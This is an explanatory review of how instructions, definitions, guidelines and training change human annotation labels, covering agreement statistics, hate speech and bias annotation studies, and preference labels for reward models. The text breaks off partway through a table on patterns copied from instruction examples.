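# How instructions, context and background information change human annotation labels

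## Annotation labels, agreement statistics and preference data

Data annotation means labeling pieces of data so that researchers can train or test a computer program on them. In language technology, the labels record human judgments, such as whether a comment is toxic, whether a summary is accurate, or which of two chatbot answers is better. The people who make these judgments are annotators (many papers call them raters, coders or labelers). Along with each item, they almost always get a question to answer, and often a definition, a rulebook, a few examples or a practice round. Everything annotators read or see besides the item is their briefing.

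The briefing annotators receive can change the labels they give. Suppose one group learns that "toxic" means any insult, and another that it means only attacks on a person's race or religion. The two groups will label the same comments differently, and a filter trained on the first group's labels will delete comments that a filter trained on the second group's lets through. The same issue affects chatbots, because developers train them partly on human judgments of which answer is better. It is harder to tell whether a more detailed briefing produces better labels or only more uniform ones, because the usual agreement statistics measure uniformity.

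### How a labelled dataset comes about

Dataset creators first collect the items to be labeled. For a study of German hate speech during the European refugee crisis, *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017) gathered 13,766 tweets using ten hashtags, then removed links, images, replies, near-duplicates and incomprehensible posts, which left 541 tweets. The creators then write a question and a fixed set of answers, and several annotators answer it for the same item without consulting each other.

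The dataset's creators then turn the annotators' answers into training data, a step called aggregation. Suppose five annotators judge a comment and three call it toxic. A majority vote stores "toxic" and discards the two dissenting answers. The creators can also store the share who called it toxic, 0.6, which researchers call a soft label, or keep each annotator's answer separately. A classifier trained on the dataset learns to predict whatever they stored. If a different briefing leads one of the three to change her answer, the majority label flips to "not toxic", while the soft label moves only from 0.6 to 0.4.

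Large projects seldom pay for five answers per item. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, a 2008 survey by Artstein and Poesio, describes the common practice, in which one annotator labels each item of the main corpus, several annotators label a small subset, and the researchers measure agreement only on that subset. Most labels in such a corpus are therefore one person's judgment under one briefing.

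The parts of a briefing that can vary are these:

- the wording of the question and the form of the answer (yes or no, a six-point scale, a choice between two texts)
- a definition, a few sentences at most, of what the label means
- guidelines, that is, detailed written rules for assigning labels, usually with examples and hard cases
- worked examples with the label that the dataset's creators consider right
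- training, such as practice rounds with feedback
- the stated purpose of the label, for instance that a platform will delete whatever annotators mark
- the text around the item, such as the earlier turns of a conversation, and information about its author
- evidence for judging whether a claim is true
- the order of the items and the company in which each one appears
- priority rules, which settle which criterion wins when two criteria, such as helpfulness and truthfulness, conflict

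Annotator briefings range from a single sentence to hundreds of pages. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) mentions 300 pages of content guidelines for Facebook's moderators that a whistleblower leaked in 2021. Pay and deadlines, though not part of the briefing, also affect labels. A flat rate per item rewards speed, and James (2026) warns in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement statistics, that tight deadlines encourage superficial judgments and may inflate agreement.

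The survey that Ross and colleagues ran on 20 of their tweets combines several of these parts. They randomly assigned 56 people to two groups. One group read Twitter's definition of hateful conduct at the start and again above every tweet, while the other saw no definition. Everyone saw the tweets in random order and answered whether each was hate speech, whether Twitter should ban it, and how offensive it was on a scale from 1 to 6. Because assignment was random, the researchers can attribute a difference between the groups, beyond sampling error, to the briefing. But they can't separate the effect of the definition from that of the first question, which also changed. One group answered it according to the definition and the other according to personal opinion. Experiments on briefings often have this problem, since changing the instruction tends to change the question too.

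### Descriptive and prescriptive annotation

Röttger and colleagues named two aims that a dataset's creators may have. One is descriptive annotation, which collects each annotator's own view, like an opinion survey, and treats disagreement as information. For example, a research team that wants to know how different groups of readers perceive insults asks each annotator "does this comment offend you?" and does not need a correct answer.

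In prescriptive annotation, the dataset's creators write one view into the guidelines and ask annotators to apply it. A content-policy team at a social media company needs this kind of annotation because it has already decided what the platform forbids and wants a model that enforces that decision consistently. An annotator who finds the policy too strict should still follow it.

Disagreement means different things under the two aims. When two moderators with the same policy document label a comment differently, either one of them misapplied the document or the document has a gap, and the team can correct the label or rewrite the rule. In an opinion survey, both answers may be right, and mistakes are hard to tell from real differences of opinion because there is no correct answer to compare them with. For this reason, Röttger and colleagues hold that agreement statistics in descriptive annotation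 can at best measure how subjective the task is and cannot measure the quality of the dataset.

Each aim has drawbacks. A survey needs respondents who represent some population, and a handful of annotators per comment does not. Röttger and colleagues cite one toxicity study that recruited 641 annotators, but for only 15 texts. Guidelines cannot cover every comment, so annotators sometimes fall back on personal judgment, and someone has to decide whose view the guidelines reflect. Röttger and colleagues think the worst outcome is to choose neither aim, because the labels then capture neither an interpretable spread of opinion nor a consistent policy. They think most creators of language datasets had made no choice. They illustrated the contrast between the two aims with an experiment on hate speech. Other researchers dispute how far either aim suits contested judgments.

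### Percentage agreement and kappa

The simplest measure of agreement between two annotators is percentage agreement, the share of items that both label the same way. Some of these matches happen by chance. Two people who label at random will match on half of the items if there are two equally likely categories, and on a third if there are three. Chance agreement is also higher when one category dominates. Artstein and Poesio give an example in which one category covers 95% of the items. Two annotators who assign labels at random in that proportion will match on 90.5% of the items, so an observed agreement of 90% is slightly worse than chance.

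Chance-corrected agreement removes this share. The best-known version is Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

The numerator is the agreement the annotators reached beyond chance, and the denominator is the most they could have reached beyond chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance agreement gives 0, and systematic disagreement gives a negative value.

Take two annotators, A and B, who label 100 comments as toxic or not toxic:

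| | B: toxic | B: not toxic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: toxic | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| A: not toxic | 5 | 80 | 85 |
| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

They agree on 10 + 80 = 90 comments, so observed agreement is 0.90. Kappa estimates chance agreement from how often each annotator uses each label. Each annotator calls 15% of the comments toxic. If they labeled at random at that rate, they would both say toxic on 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225 of the comments and both say not toxic on 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225, so chance agreement is 0.745. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) = 0.155 / 0.255, or about 0.61.

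Kappa is 0.61, well below the raw agreement of 0.90, because B agreed with only 10 of A's 15 "toxic" labels. Artstein and Poesio show that when one label is rare, kappa comes close to this proportion, here two thirds. The 80 comments that both labeled "not toxic" contribute little to kappa, because two inattentive annotators who clicked "not toxic" nearly every time would also have agreed on most of them.

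The same observed agreement gives a higher chance-corrected value when the labels are balanced. *SPOT* (2025), a corpus of French Facebook comments, reports a raw agreement of 0.907 among three annotators on a sample of 500, almost the same as in the example, but a chance-corrected value of 0.80. These two figures imply that chance agreement was only slightly above 0.5.

This sensitivity matters when researchers compare two briefings. Suppose a narrower definition of toxicity leads A and B to agree on "toxic" for 2 comments and "not toxic" for 88, while each labels a different 5 of the remaining 10 as toxic. Observed agreement remains 0.90, but chance agreement rises to 0.87 and kappa falls to 0.23. The annotators disagree on as many comments as before, but they now label so few as toxic that their agreement on toxic comments is poor. A reader who sees only the two kappas could conclude that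 the definition confused people, so a comparison of briefings should also report the share of comments given each label.

### More annotators, missing labels and scales

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two annotators. Fleiss' kappa allows any fixed number of labels per item and measures agreement by counting pairs. If three annotators split two to one on a comment, one of the three possible pairs agrees, so the comment scores 0.33. The observed agreement is the average score over all comments. To calculate chance agreement, Fleiss pooled the labels of all annotators, whereas Cohen kept each annotator's label shares separate. Fleiss' kappa therefore generalizes the older Scott's pi rather than Cohen's kappa.

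Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Krippendorff's alpha accepts any number of annotators, tolerates missing labels and can treat small disagreements as less serious than large ones. *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) gives an example in which five people rated how 40 newspaper articles portrayed a political candidate's chances, on four steps from "sure loser" to "likely winner". The raters skipped some articles and made 159 of 200 possible judgments. Alpha was 0.76 when the four steps were treated as an ordered scale, but 0.48 when they were treated as unrelated categories, because most of the disagreements were only one step apart. The choice of how to weight disagreements changed alpha more than many changes to the annotators' briefing could.

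Krippendorff's alpha, Cohen's kappa and Scott's pi are nearly equal when two annotators have labeled every item yes or no. Hayes and Krippendorff explain that alpha approaches Scott's pi as the sample grows, although James calls alpha mathematically equivalent to Cohen's kappa in this case. In the worked example, where A and B have identical label shares, all three are about 0.61.

Ross and colleagues report that Krippendorff recommends an alpha of at least 0.80, or 0.66 for uses where some uncertainty does no harm (Artstein and Poesio give the lower threshold as 0.67). The example's 0.61 falls below both, but it counts as "substantial" on the scale that the statisticians Landis and Koch proposed in 1977, which many medical researchers follow. After reviewing a decade of practice, Artstein and Poesio call the choice of a threshold "little more than a black art". Skewed labels complicate that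 choice further. *But what is your honest answer?* (2025) reports alphas near zero for several single-choice questions and attributes them largely to lopsided answers.

### Why agreement is not validity

According to Hayes and Krippendorff, these statistics test reliability, which is whether different people working independently from the same instructions produce the same data. Validity is the degree to which a label measures what it is meant to measure. Artstein (2012), in *Agreement as a window to the process of corpus annotation*, illustrates reliability with two thermometers. A mercury thermometer whose repeated readings vary by 0.1 degrees is more reliable than an infrared one whose readings vary by 0.4. But if the mercury thermometer's scale is five degrees too high, it will consistently give the wrong temperature.

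Annotators can agree closely on labels that measure the wrong thing. Suppose the guidelines for a toxicity dataset define a comment as toxic if and only if it contains a swear word. Two attentive annotators will reach a kappa close to 1, but their labels will measure swearing. They will mark "that was a damn good goal" as toxic and a polite paragraph on why immigrants are subhuman as non-toxic. Agreement can also come from shared assumptions. Artstein and Poesio point out that two witnesses of an event may "share the same prejudice" and both be wrong. Similarly, long-standing collaborators may agree because they know what the project is looking for, regardless of the written instructions.

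Annotators may disagree because a comment is truly ambiguous, so low agreement does not prove that their labels are worthless. Artstein and Poesio still treat reliability as a precondition of validity, arguing that if annotators contradict each other, some of them are wrong or the scheme does not fit the data. This argument assumes that each item has a single right answer, which is a rule of prescriptive annotation but not of descriptive annotation. Test-retest consistency, the rate at which an annotator gives an item the same label a second time, helps to distinguish carelessness from settled opinion, but an annotator can also be consistently wrong.

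Evidence that labels are valid has to come from outside the agreement statistics. James recommends comparing labels with external references and publishing ambiguous cases. Such references exist for claims about historical dates, but toxicity has none that all sides accept, so a team can only check whether its labels match its own policy or the reactions of the people it wants to protect.

Artstein and Poesio cite simulations by Reidsma and Carletta in which models learned well from noisy labels if the disagreements were random, but learned badly from fairly reliable labels if the disagreements followed a pattern. An instruction that shifts all annotators' labels in the same direction also creates a pattern, but agreement statistics can't detect it because it produces no disagreement.

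### Preference labels and reward models

For chatbots, the most consequential annotation task is comparing responses. A preference label is a judgment that one model response to a prompt is better than another. Developers use these labels in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They train a reward model on the labels to score responses, then train the chatbot to produce responses that score well.

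*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The researchers hired about 40 contractors after a screening test and fine-tuned the language model GPT-3 on example answers the contractors wrote. The contractors then ranked several outputs for each of about 33,000 training prompts, and the researchers fitted a reward model to the rankings. Finally, an algorithm adjusted the language model to earn higher scores from the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues write that this aligns the model with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers, and not with human values in general.

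Lambert stresses in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, that preference labels are relative. The chosen response is often not correct; both may be wrong, and the annotator picks the less wrong one. Annotators often answer on a graded scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", which developers commonly reduce to a choice between A and B before training. Preference annotators also work from instructions. The buyer and supplier of the data agree beforehand on long documents that cover corner cases and priorities.

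To turn choices into scores, developers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that each response has a score r and that the gap between two scores fixes the probability of a preference:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

When two options have equal scores, each has a 0.5 probability of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the probability for the higher-scoring option to 0.73, and a three-point lead raises it to 0.95. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change it.

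Training looks for the scores that make the annotators' actual choices most probable. As Lambert shows in *Reward Modeling*, this amounts to minimising, averaged over all labelled pairs, the loss

loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The reward model's loss is the cross-entropy between the annotator's choice and the model's predicted probability. The loss is 0.31 if the model scores the chosen response one point above the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores it one point below. In the second case, training pushes the two scores towards the annotator's order.

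When annotators split on a pair, the loss is lowest when the predicted probability of choosing A equals the share who chose A. If 60% choose A, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is log(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. If a new instruction, such as "prefer the shorter answer", raises that share to 90%, the gap grows to about 2.20. The loss doesn't depend on why annotators chose an answer, so their own taste and a rule from the instructions affect the scores in the same way.

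## Written definitions and detailed guidelines

A short written definition can change the labels annotators give, but in two well-known experiments on hate speech it did not make them agree. In one of those experiments, detailed guidelines led to much higher agreement. Later studies suggest that length matters little, and that agreement depends more on whether the text settles the cases annotators would otherwise label differently. Even with detailed rules, agreement is often much lower than in that hate speech experiment.

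### Twitter's definition and the German tweets

Ross and colleagues surveyed people about 20 German tweets. They showed 25 people Twitter's definition of hateful conduct above every tweet and showed 31 people no definition. Twitter wrote the definition as a rule that barred its users from promoting violence against other people, or directly attacking or threatening them, on the basis of ten characteristics such as race, national origin or religious affiliation.

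| | With definition | Without definition | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called the tweet hate speech | 32.6% | 40.3% | 0.26 |
| Wanted Twitter to ban it | 32.6% | 17.6% | 0.01 |
| Mean offensiveness (1 to 6) | 3.49 | 3.42 | 0.55 |

The p value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the definition had no effect. Only the difference in the ban answers is hard to explain by chance.

Agreement was very low in both groups. Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 across the three questions, and the definition did not raise it consistently. Before the survey, six members of the research team had labeled the larger corpus in pairs, and their alpha was only 0.38 even though they knew the published definitions of hate speech.

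Participants who had read the definition gave different answers to the hate speech question and the ban question in only 18 of 500 cases (3.6%). The group that had not seen the definition called tweets hate speech more than twice as often as they wanted them banned, so their two answers must have differed in at least 22.7% of cases (calculated from the table). Ross and colleagues concluded that the first group had aligned their own opinion with the definition.

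A simpler explanation is that these participants answered consistently. The definition listed what Twitter did not allow, so anyone who had just judged that a tweet fell under it would have had to reject Twitter's own rule to say that the tweet should stay up. Participants could give matching answers without changing their minds about hate speech or free speech. The offensiveness ratings fit this explanation slightly better, since the two groups found the tweets about equally offensive, but they don't settle the matter because a person can come to favor a ban without finding a tweet any more offensive. The survey did not ask the ban question first or repeat it some days later without the definition, either of which would help to separate the two explanations. The question about hate speech also differed between the groups, as the previous section explained, so the rise in ban answers is an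 effect of the definition and the new question together.

Ross and colleagues also compared, tweet by tweet, the share of each group that called it hate speech. These shares correlated at 0.895, even though the alphas were below 0.3, because an average over 25 or 31 people can be stable even when individuals disagree widely. If two groups of this size had answered exactly the same question with an alpha of 0.2, their averages should correlate at about 0.87 (calculated here with the Spearman-Brown formula for the reliability of an average). The definition therefore did little to change which tweets people found most hateful.

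### Three groups and 200 contested posts

Röttger and colleagues tested much more extensive instructions. They recruited 60 people in the UK through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and randomly assigned them to three groups of 20, each with ten men and ten women. All 60 labeled the same 200 English-language Twitter posts, in the same order, as hateful or not. The posts came from an older hate speech corpus by Davidson and colleagues and included only those on which the three original annotators had split two to one. The majority had labeled half of these posts hateful and the other half not hateful.

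One group said whether they personally felt the post was hateful. The other two judged whether it met the criteria for hate speech. One of these saw a one-sentence definition of hate speech as abuse that targets a protected group, or its members for belonging to it. The other could open a full set of guidelines through a link.

| Group | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa | Implied chance agreement |
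|---|---|---|---|
| Own view | 73.9% | 0.20 | 67% |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 | 68% |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 | 71% |

The last column is arithmetic and does not come from the paper. Solving the kappa formula for chance gives

chance = (observed − kappa) / (1 − kappa)

For the guideline group, that is (0.937 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78) = 0.157 / 0.22, or about 0.71. This group achieved about 22 of the 29 percentage points available above chance, and the short-definition group about 5 of 32.

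Chance agreement equals p² + (1 − p)², where p is the share of answers with the rarer label, so the three values imply shares of about 21%, 20% and 17%. Shifts in label frequencies can distort comparisons of kappa, but these shares are too close together to explain its jump. The rarer label was probably "hateful", though this can't be determined from chance agreement alone. If so, all three groups used it far less than the original annotators, who had marked half of these posts as hateful by majority vote.

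The difference in agreement between the guideline group and each of the other two is far larger than sampling error would explain. The own-view and short-definition groups had similar agreement and did not differ systematically in which posts their members disagreed about. Röttger and colleagues infer that people given only a brief definition mostly apply their personal view, even when asked whether a post meets the criteria.

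The comparison between the short definition and the detailed guidelines nearly isolates the effect of the guidelines, because both groups answered the same question. However, only the guideline group also read that the researchers wanted objective judgments and that annotators should disregard their own feelings. That one sentence probably can't account for the rise in kappa from 0.15 to 0.78, but the experiment did not measure its effect separately.

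The design has other limits. Röttger and colleagues tested one set of guidelines as a whole, so the result doesn't show whether the rules, the explanations or the examples raised agreement. They also tested it on posts chosen because people had disagreed about them, which left a lot of room for improvement. An ordinary sample would leave less because, as they point out, annotators can agree very well on clear-cut hate and non-hate with minimal guidelines. Finally, they measured only agreement and did not compare the labels with those of someone who knew how each rule was meant to apply, so the result doesn't show whether the guideline group applied the rules correctly.

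### What a short definition leaves undecided

Hate speech definitions rely on abstract words, such as "directly attack" in Twitter's definition and "abusive" in the one-sentence definition from the later experiment. Two annotators can accept the same definition and still disagree about what counts as hate speech. Assimakopoulos, Vella Muskat and colleagues (2020), in *Annotating for Hate Speech*, explain this with a scale by the scholar Cortese. It runs from unintentional discrimination, such as using an outdated name for a group, through conscious insult to incitement to hatred and then to violence. Most hate speech laws cover only the upper two steps, but in everyday speech people also use the term for the lower two. An annotator who has read only a brief definition still has to decide where on this scale hate speech begins.

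The definition does not cover some cases. Ross and colleagues collected their tweets during a refugee crisis, but refugee status was not among Twitter's ten characteristics. They describe the sentence "the refugees will live off our money" as clearly a generalization and perhaps unfair, but not clearly hate speech. To label it, an annotator has to decide, without help from the definition, whether an attack on refugees is an attack on national origin and whether an accusation of freeloading is an attack at all.

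A definition also rarely contains rules for borderline items, such as an ironic insult or a comment that accuses someone else of hatred. *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations* (2026) gave annotators four principles. Explicit statements of hate count as hateful unless they are clearly ironic or non-literal, and accusing someone of being hateful does not count unless the comment is degrading in some other way. These two rules settle cases that would otherwise divide annotators. The other two principles are weaker, because demeaning language is only "typically" hateful and slurs are "often indicative" of hate, so annotators still have to recognize the exceptions themselves.

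### Hate speech criteria as a list of decisions

One way to make a definition more precise is to list the decisions it has to contain. *Hate Speech Criteria* (Khurana, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2022) lists five, drawn up with help from law and social science. It proposes no single correct definition, because a platform that wants a pleasant environment and a police force that looks for criminal offenses need different ones, but both have to make the same five decisions. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (Bhandari, 2023) applies the list to an imaginary dataset of hate against sexual minorities.

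| Criterion | What the dataset's creators decide | Bhandari's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Target groups | Which groups count as possible victims | Groups defined by sexual orientation |
| Social status | Whether abuse of dominant groups counts always, never, or only under stricter conditions | Never |
| Speaker | Whether it matters who wrote the text, for instance a group member reclaiming a slur | Not considered |
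| Negative reference | What links the abuse to the group: a stereotype, a group characteristic or a slur | At least one of the three |
| Possible consequence | Whether the text must incite violence or hatred, or whether inciting discrimination or insulting the group is enough | Any of the four |

The sentence "They should lock you up!" is threatening, but under Khurana and colleagues' fourth criterion it isn't hate speech, even if the person addressed belongs to a protected group, because the text doesn't refer to the group. If the writer adds a slur for the group, it becomes hate speech. An annotator with this rule can check whether the text refers to the group and doesn't have to judge how hateful the sentence feels.

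Most existing datasets leave several of these decisions open. Khurana and colleagues reviewed 20 English hate speech datasets. Eighteen specify target groups, but only six specify how the abuse must refer to the group, and none covers the speaker's characteristics. The Davidson corpus, from which Röttger and colleagues later took their contested posts, is one of the two that don't specify target groups.

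The creators may also leave a criterion open on purpose. A team that wants to learn which groups people regard as victims of hate speech should not give annotators a list of groups. Bhandari's imaginary team wants diverse opinions, so it would ask whether a text is hateful "in your opinion" and use a five-point scale. The criteria then limit what annotators disagree about without forcing them to agree.

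Khurana and colleagues name several difficulties that the criteria don't resolve. One is severity, since "Throw tomatoes at them!" and "Gun them down!" both call for violence but differ greatly in degree. Another is distinguishing attacks on a religion, which many Western countries permit, from attacks on its followers. They give #BanIslam as a case where that legal distinction makes little sense. They propose discussing severity with examples, but did not test whether annotators who use the five criteria agree more.

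Assimakopoulos and colleagues gave 24 people, mostly academics and students, 15 comments from Maltese news sites. Twelve read the definition of hate speech in the Maltese Criminal Code and answered yes or no to whether each comment was hate speech. The other twelve did not have to use the term. They answered whether the comment's attitude was positive, negative or neutral, whether a negative attitude targeted an individual or a group, and how the writer expressed it, for example through a stereotype, an insult, a suggestion or a threat. The researchers then used these answers to label a comment as hate speech if it was negative, targeted a minority or its members, and contained a suggestion or a threat.

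Agreement was 76.8% with the legal definition and 84.6% with the separate questions. The paper reports Fleiss' kappas of 0.54 and 0.69, and Randolph's kappas of 0.48 and 0.58. Randolph's kappa treats all labels as equally likely, so with two labels it sets chance agreement at 0.5. Calculating it from the agreement percentages gives 0.54 and 0.69, the values reported for Fleiss' kappa. The table's two kappa rows may therefore be swapped, but agreement is higher with the separate questions on either measure.

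Part of this gain comes from moving the hardest decision from the annotators to the researchers, who apply the same formula to every comment. Annotators still disagreed considerably about how a comment expressed its negative attitude, but much of that disagreement does not affect the final label. If one person sees an insult and another a stereotype, the label stays the same because the formula depends only on suggestions and threats. The size of the advantage is also very uncertain with only 15 comments.

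### Longer definitions and stricter requirements

If detail raises agreement, longer definitions might work better than short ones. *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (Wessel, Spinde and colleagues, 2026) varied the length and content of definitions separately. The study used three definitions for each of four kinds of media bias, each in a short and a long version. For linguistic bias, the three definitions concerned slanted word choice, grammar that obscures or shifts who is responsible for an action, and demeaning labels for people. The study randomly assigned definitions to 354 people in the United States, who each rated six news articles on all four kinds of bias, from 1 to 6.

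The content of the definitions had a larger effect than their length. Mean ratings of linguistic bias were 3.77 under the word-choice definition, 3.40 under the grammar definition and 2.97 under the one about demeaning labels. The differences were smaller for gender, political and context bias, but still statistically detectable. Length had a detectable effect only for linguistic bias, where the long versions raised the mean from 3.24 to 3.50. For three of the four kinds of bias, changing the definition most affected the ratings of articles in the middle of the scale, where the judgment was already difficult.

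Agreement (alpha) was 0.35 among people who shared a short definition and 0.40 among those who shared a long one. This small gain is based on the 15% of article-definition combinations that more than one person rated. Agreement varied much more by kind of bias, from 0.56 for political bias to 0.11 for gender bias. Annotators rated all 24 definitions as about equally clear, so they probably did not disagree because they had trouble understanding the text. Those who felt more confident gave more extreme ratings, but Wessel and colleagues do not take that confidence as a sign of agreement.

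These results seem to conflict with the gain that Röttger and colleagues found, but the two teams added different kinds of text. Wessel and colleagues deliberately filled the long versions with explanations and examples that reinforced the same idea, and included no edge cases or examples of what does not count. People also rated whether an article was biased "in my opinion", which invites a personal view. The experiment is good evidence that restating a definition at greater length does little, but it did not test rules for difficult cases.

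Making a definition more demanding also does not always make it easier to apply. *The Sensitivity of Annotator Bias to Task Definitions in Argument Mining* (Thorn Jakobsen, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) compares four published definitions for deciding whether a sentence is an argument, a task used in argument mining, the automatic detection of arguments in text. The first requires only an opinionated, claim-like statement. The second requires a claim that clearly supports or contests a topic, which annotators test by checking whether the sentence fits naturally after "because" in a statement of what one thinks about the topic. The third also requires evidence or reasoning, and the fourth has a stricter evidence requirement.

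Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues had 1,013 people in the United States label 600 sentences about cloning and the minimum wage. They balanced the annotators by gender and by liberal or conservative politics, so that each sentence received one label from each of the four resulting groups under each of the four guidelines. The most demanding guideline produced the fewest "argument" labels, but agreement did not follow the same order. The third guideline had the most even agreement between groups, and its labels best matched those already in the corpus, though the corpus's creators had used the same definition. Under the first, least demanding guideline, the groups did not differ significantly in how often they said "argument", but agreement was low because they applied the label to different sentences.

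Under all four guidelines, agreement between the demographic groups was much lower than the original teams had reported. Those teams reported kappas of 0.58 for the second guideline, 0.72 (experts) and about 0.4 (non-experts) for the third, and 0.45 for the fourth. Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues attribute the gap to social differences in how people interpret guidelines. Lack of practice may also have contributed, since each person read one guideline and then labeled only about ten sentences. The researchers had also adapted the guidelines to make them comparable, and had to reconstruct the third from its published description. Still, the experiment shows that a guideline that worked for its creators may work much less well with a large, varied group of newcomers.

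### Agreement in recent datasets with detailed rules

All annotators of the recent datasets below received detailed instructions, so these datasets have no comparison group, unlike the three-group experiment. High or low agreement may therefore reflect the subject, the items or the annotators rather than the instructions. The figures do show how much agreement teams get in practice when they take guidelines seriously.

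Annotators for *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025), a toxicity dataset, received detailed instructions and three rounds of training. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.56 for toxicity and 0.66 for which social group a text targets. The paper lists earlier toxicity datasets with alphas of 0.46, 0.51 and 0.64, so agreement on toxicity was ordinary despite the extra preparation. Detailed instructions therefore do not always bring annotators close to consensus on toxicity.

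Rules seem to work better when annotators have to find something identifiable in the text. The guidelines for *EvidenceOutcomes* (2025) have 15 main rules for marking the outcomes that a clinical trial measured, including which phrases to leave out. On 360 abstracts, the main annotator agreed with two others at an average kappa of 0.75, close to the 0.78 of the guideline group in the hate speech experiment. But the *EvidenceOutcomes* annotators were looking for outcomes that were usually stated outright, and they did not have to judge what is offensive.

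Strict rules can also govern the form of an answer and leave its content open. Pastor and Oostdijk (2026), in *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*, studied enthymemes, which are arguments with an unstated premise or conclusion. Their annotators had to name the pattern of reasoning behind a tweet, such as an appeal to inconsistency, and write out the missing part so that the conclusion followed logically. Anyone can check whether a reconstruction is complete, but several complete reconstructions may fit the same tweet, and the pattern of reasoning only narrows the choice. Five annotators worked for four months, and their agreement on whether a tweet contained an enthymeme at all was 0.52 (alpha). Pastor and Oostdijk consider moderate agreement normal for such a task and kept the differing interpretations in the dataset.

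### The cost of writing and revising guidelines

Dataset creators can rarely write adequate guidelines on the first attempt, because they don't know which cases will be difficult until annotators try to label them. They therefore test a draft on a small batch, discuss the disagreements and revise. For *Annotating Errors in English Learners' Written Language Production* (2025), two annotators labeled 456 items in three batches and updated the guidelines after the first and second. They chose the same error type for 63% of items in the first batch, 69% in the second and 76% in the third. Agreement on which text to highlight also rose sharply after a major rewrite of the highlighting rules.

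The revised text probably doesn't account for the whole improvement, because the two annotators had also discussed their disagreements and gained practice, and both had helped write the paper. Someone who read only the final guidelines might not reach 76%. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), a new annotator joined two returning ones to label stigmatizing language about mental illness. The newcomer's agreement with them on whether stigma was present was only 0.08 and 0.11 by AC1, another chance-corrected measure. These figures come from a small subset and are uncertain, but they suggest that the returning annotators shared an understanding that the written rules did not contain. The team revised the guidelines after discussing such disagreements.

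Each revision also makes earlier labels out of date. For *ALTO* (2026), a corpus of technology-facilitated gender-based violence in Arabic, French and Swahili, the researchers met the annotators after each of the first two batches and refined the guidelines. Annotators then had to relabel the earlier items under the new rules, and the researchers kept only the latest label. If a project skips this step, its dataset will contain labels made under two definitions, and a model trained on it will learn a mixture of both.

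Detailed rules also take time to apply. In *CQA-Eval* (2025), experts judged long answers to medical questions either as a whole or in finer detail. The finer-grained judgments took an average of 460 seconds per answer, against 239 for the whole answer. Agreement on whether answers communicated risks was low in both conditions. Judging only three sampled sentences brought the time back down, without lowering agreement relative to the full fine-grained version. Because more detail does not always help, the researchers recommend a pilot study to find which level suits each question.

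Even long guidelines leave gaps, some of which are visible in the rules themselves. Röttger and colleagues describe an earlier hate speech dataset whose annotators used 11 fine-grained criteria. One was whether a tweet "uses a problematic hashtag", which leaves each annotator to decide what is problematic. Other gaps appear only in the labels. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) compared annotators who recorded opinions about particular features of a product or service. It found systematic misreadings and concluded that parts of its guidelines had remained ambiguous.

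It is also hard to tell when the remaining disagreement comes from the items rather than the guidelines. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) used about 50 pilot items to find missing rules, revised the guidelines, and then had five people label every item. All five chose different labels on only about 1% of items, which the researchers took as a sign that the remaining disagreements were true borderline cases. This is weak evidence, because five people choosing at random among the five categories would all differ on only 3.8% of items (5!/5⁵). A rule with two plausible readings would also usually split five annotators three to two or four to one, as would a true borderline case. To tell the two apart, a team could ask annotators which rule they applied and how they understood it.

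## Examples, practice rounds and annotator training

Written rules leave some cases open, so dataset creators also put worked examples into the instructions, give annotators practice items with known answers, and test them before labeling begins. They may also hold calibration meetings, where annotators discuss items they labeled differently. *Help Me Write a Story* (2025), a study of AI feedback on stories, combined several of these steps. Annotators worked through a tutorial with examples and then had to pass a quiz on three stories that experts had labeled. The researchers checked everyone's work after each batch, removed the labels of annotators who failed, and had other people redo about 360 responses.

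Training can make annotators agree more with each other, match an expert's answers more closely, or get better at labeling items unlike those they practiced on, but it may improve one of these without improving the others. If every toxic comment in a practice set attacks immigrants, annotators may conclude that only hostility to immigrants counts as toxic. They will then agree with each other and match the experts on similar comments, but miss an attack on disabled people.

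### Patterns in instruction examples

People who read examples also copy features that the dataset's creators did not mean to teach. The clearest evidence comes from tasks in which annotators write text. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) studied the instructions for 14 language-model benchmarks, most of them question-answering benchmarks with questions written by crowdworkers. For each benchmark, the researchers looked for repeated sequences of at least two words in the instruction examples, merged similar ones, and took the most frequent as the dominant pattern. They then searched the collected data for that pattern.

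The dominant pattern appeared in 73% of the instruction examples on average and in about 60% of the collected items. In the benchmark QASC, "What is" appeared in 57% of the examples and 48% of the questions. HotpotQA tests similar reasoning but had a different dominant pattern in both its examples and its questions. Parmar and colleagues therefore attribute the patterns to the instructions rather than the task.

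They name five benchmarks in which annotators used the pattern even more often than the examples did:

| Benchmark | Dominant pattern | Instruction examples | Training data | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClariQ | "Are you", "would you" or "do you" | 72.2% | 85.1% | 89.0% |
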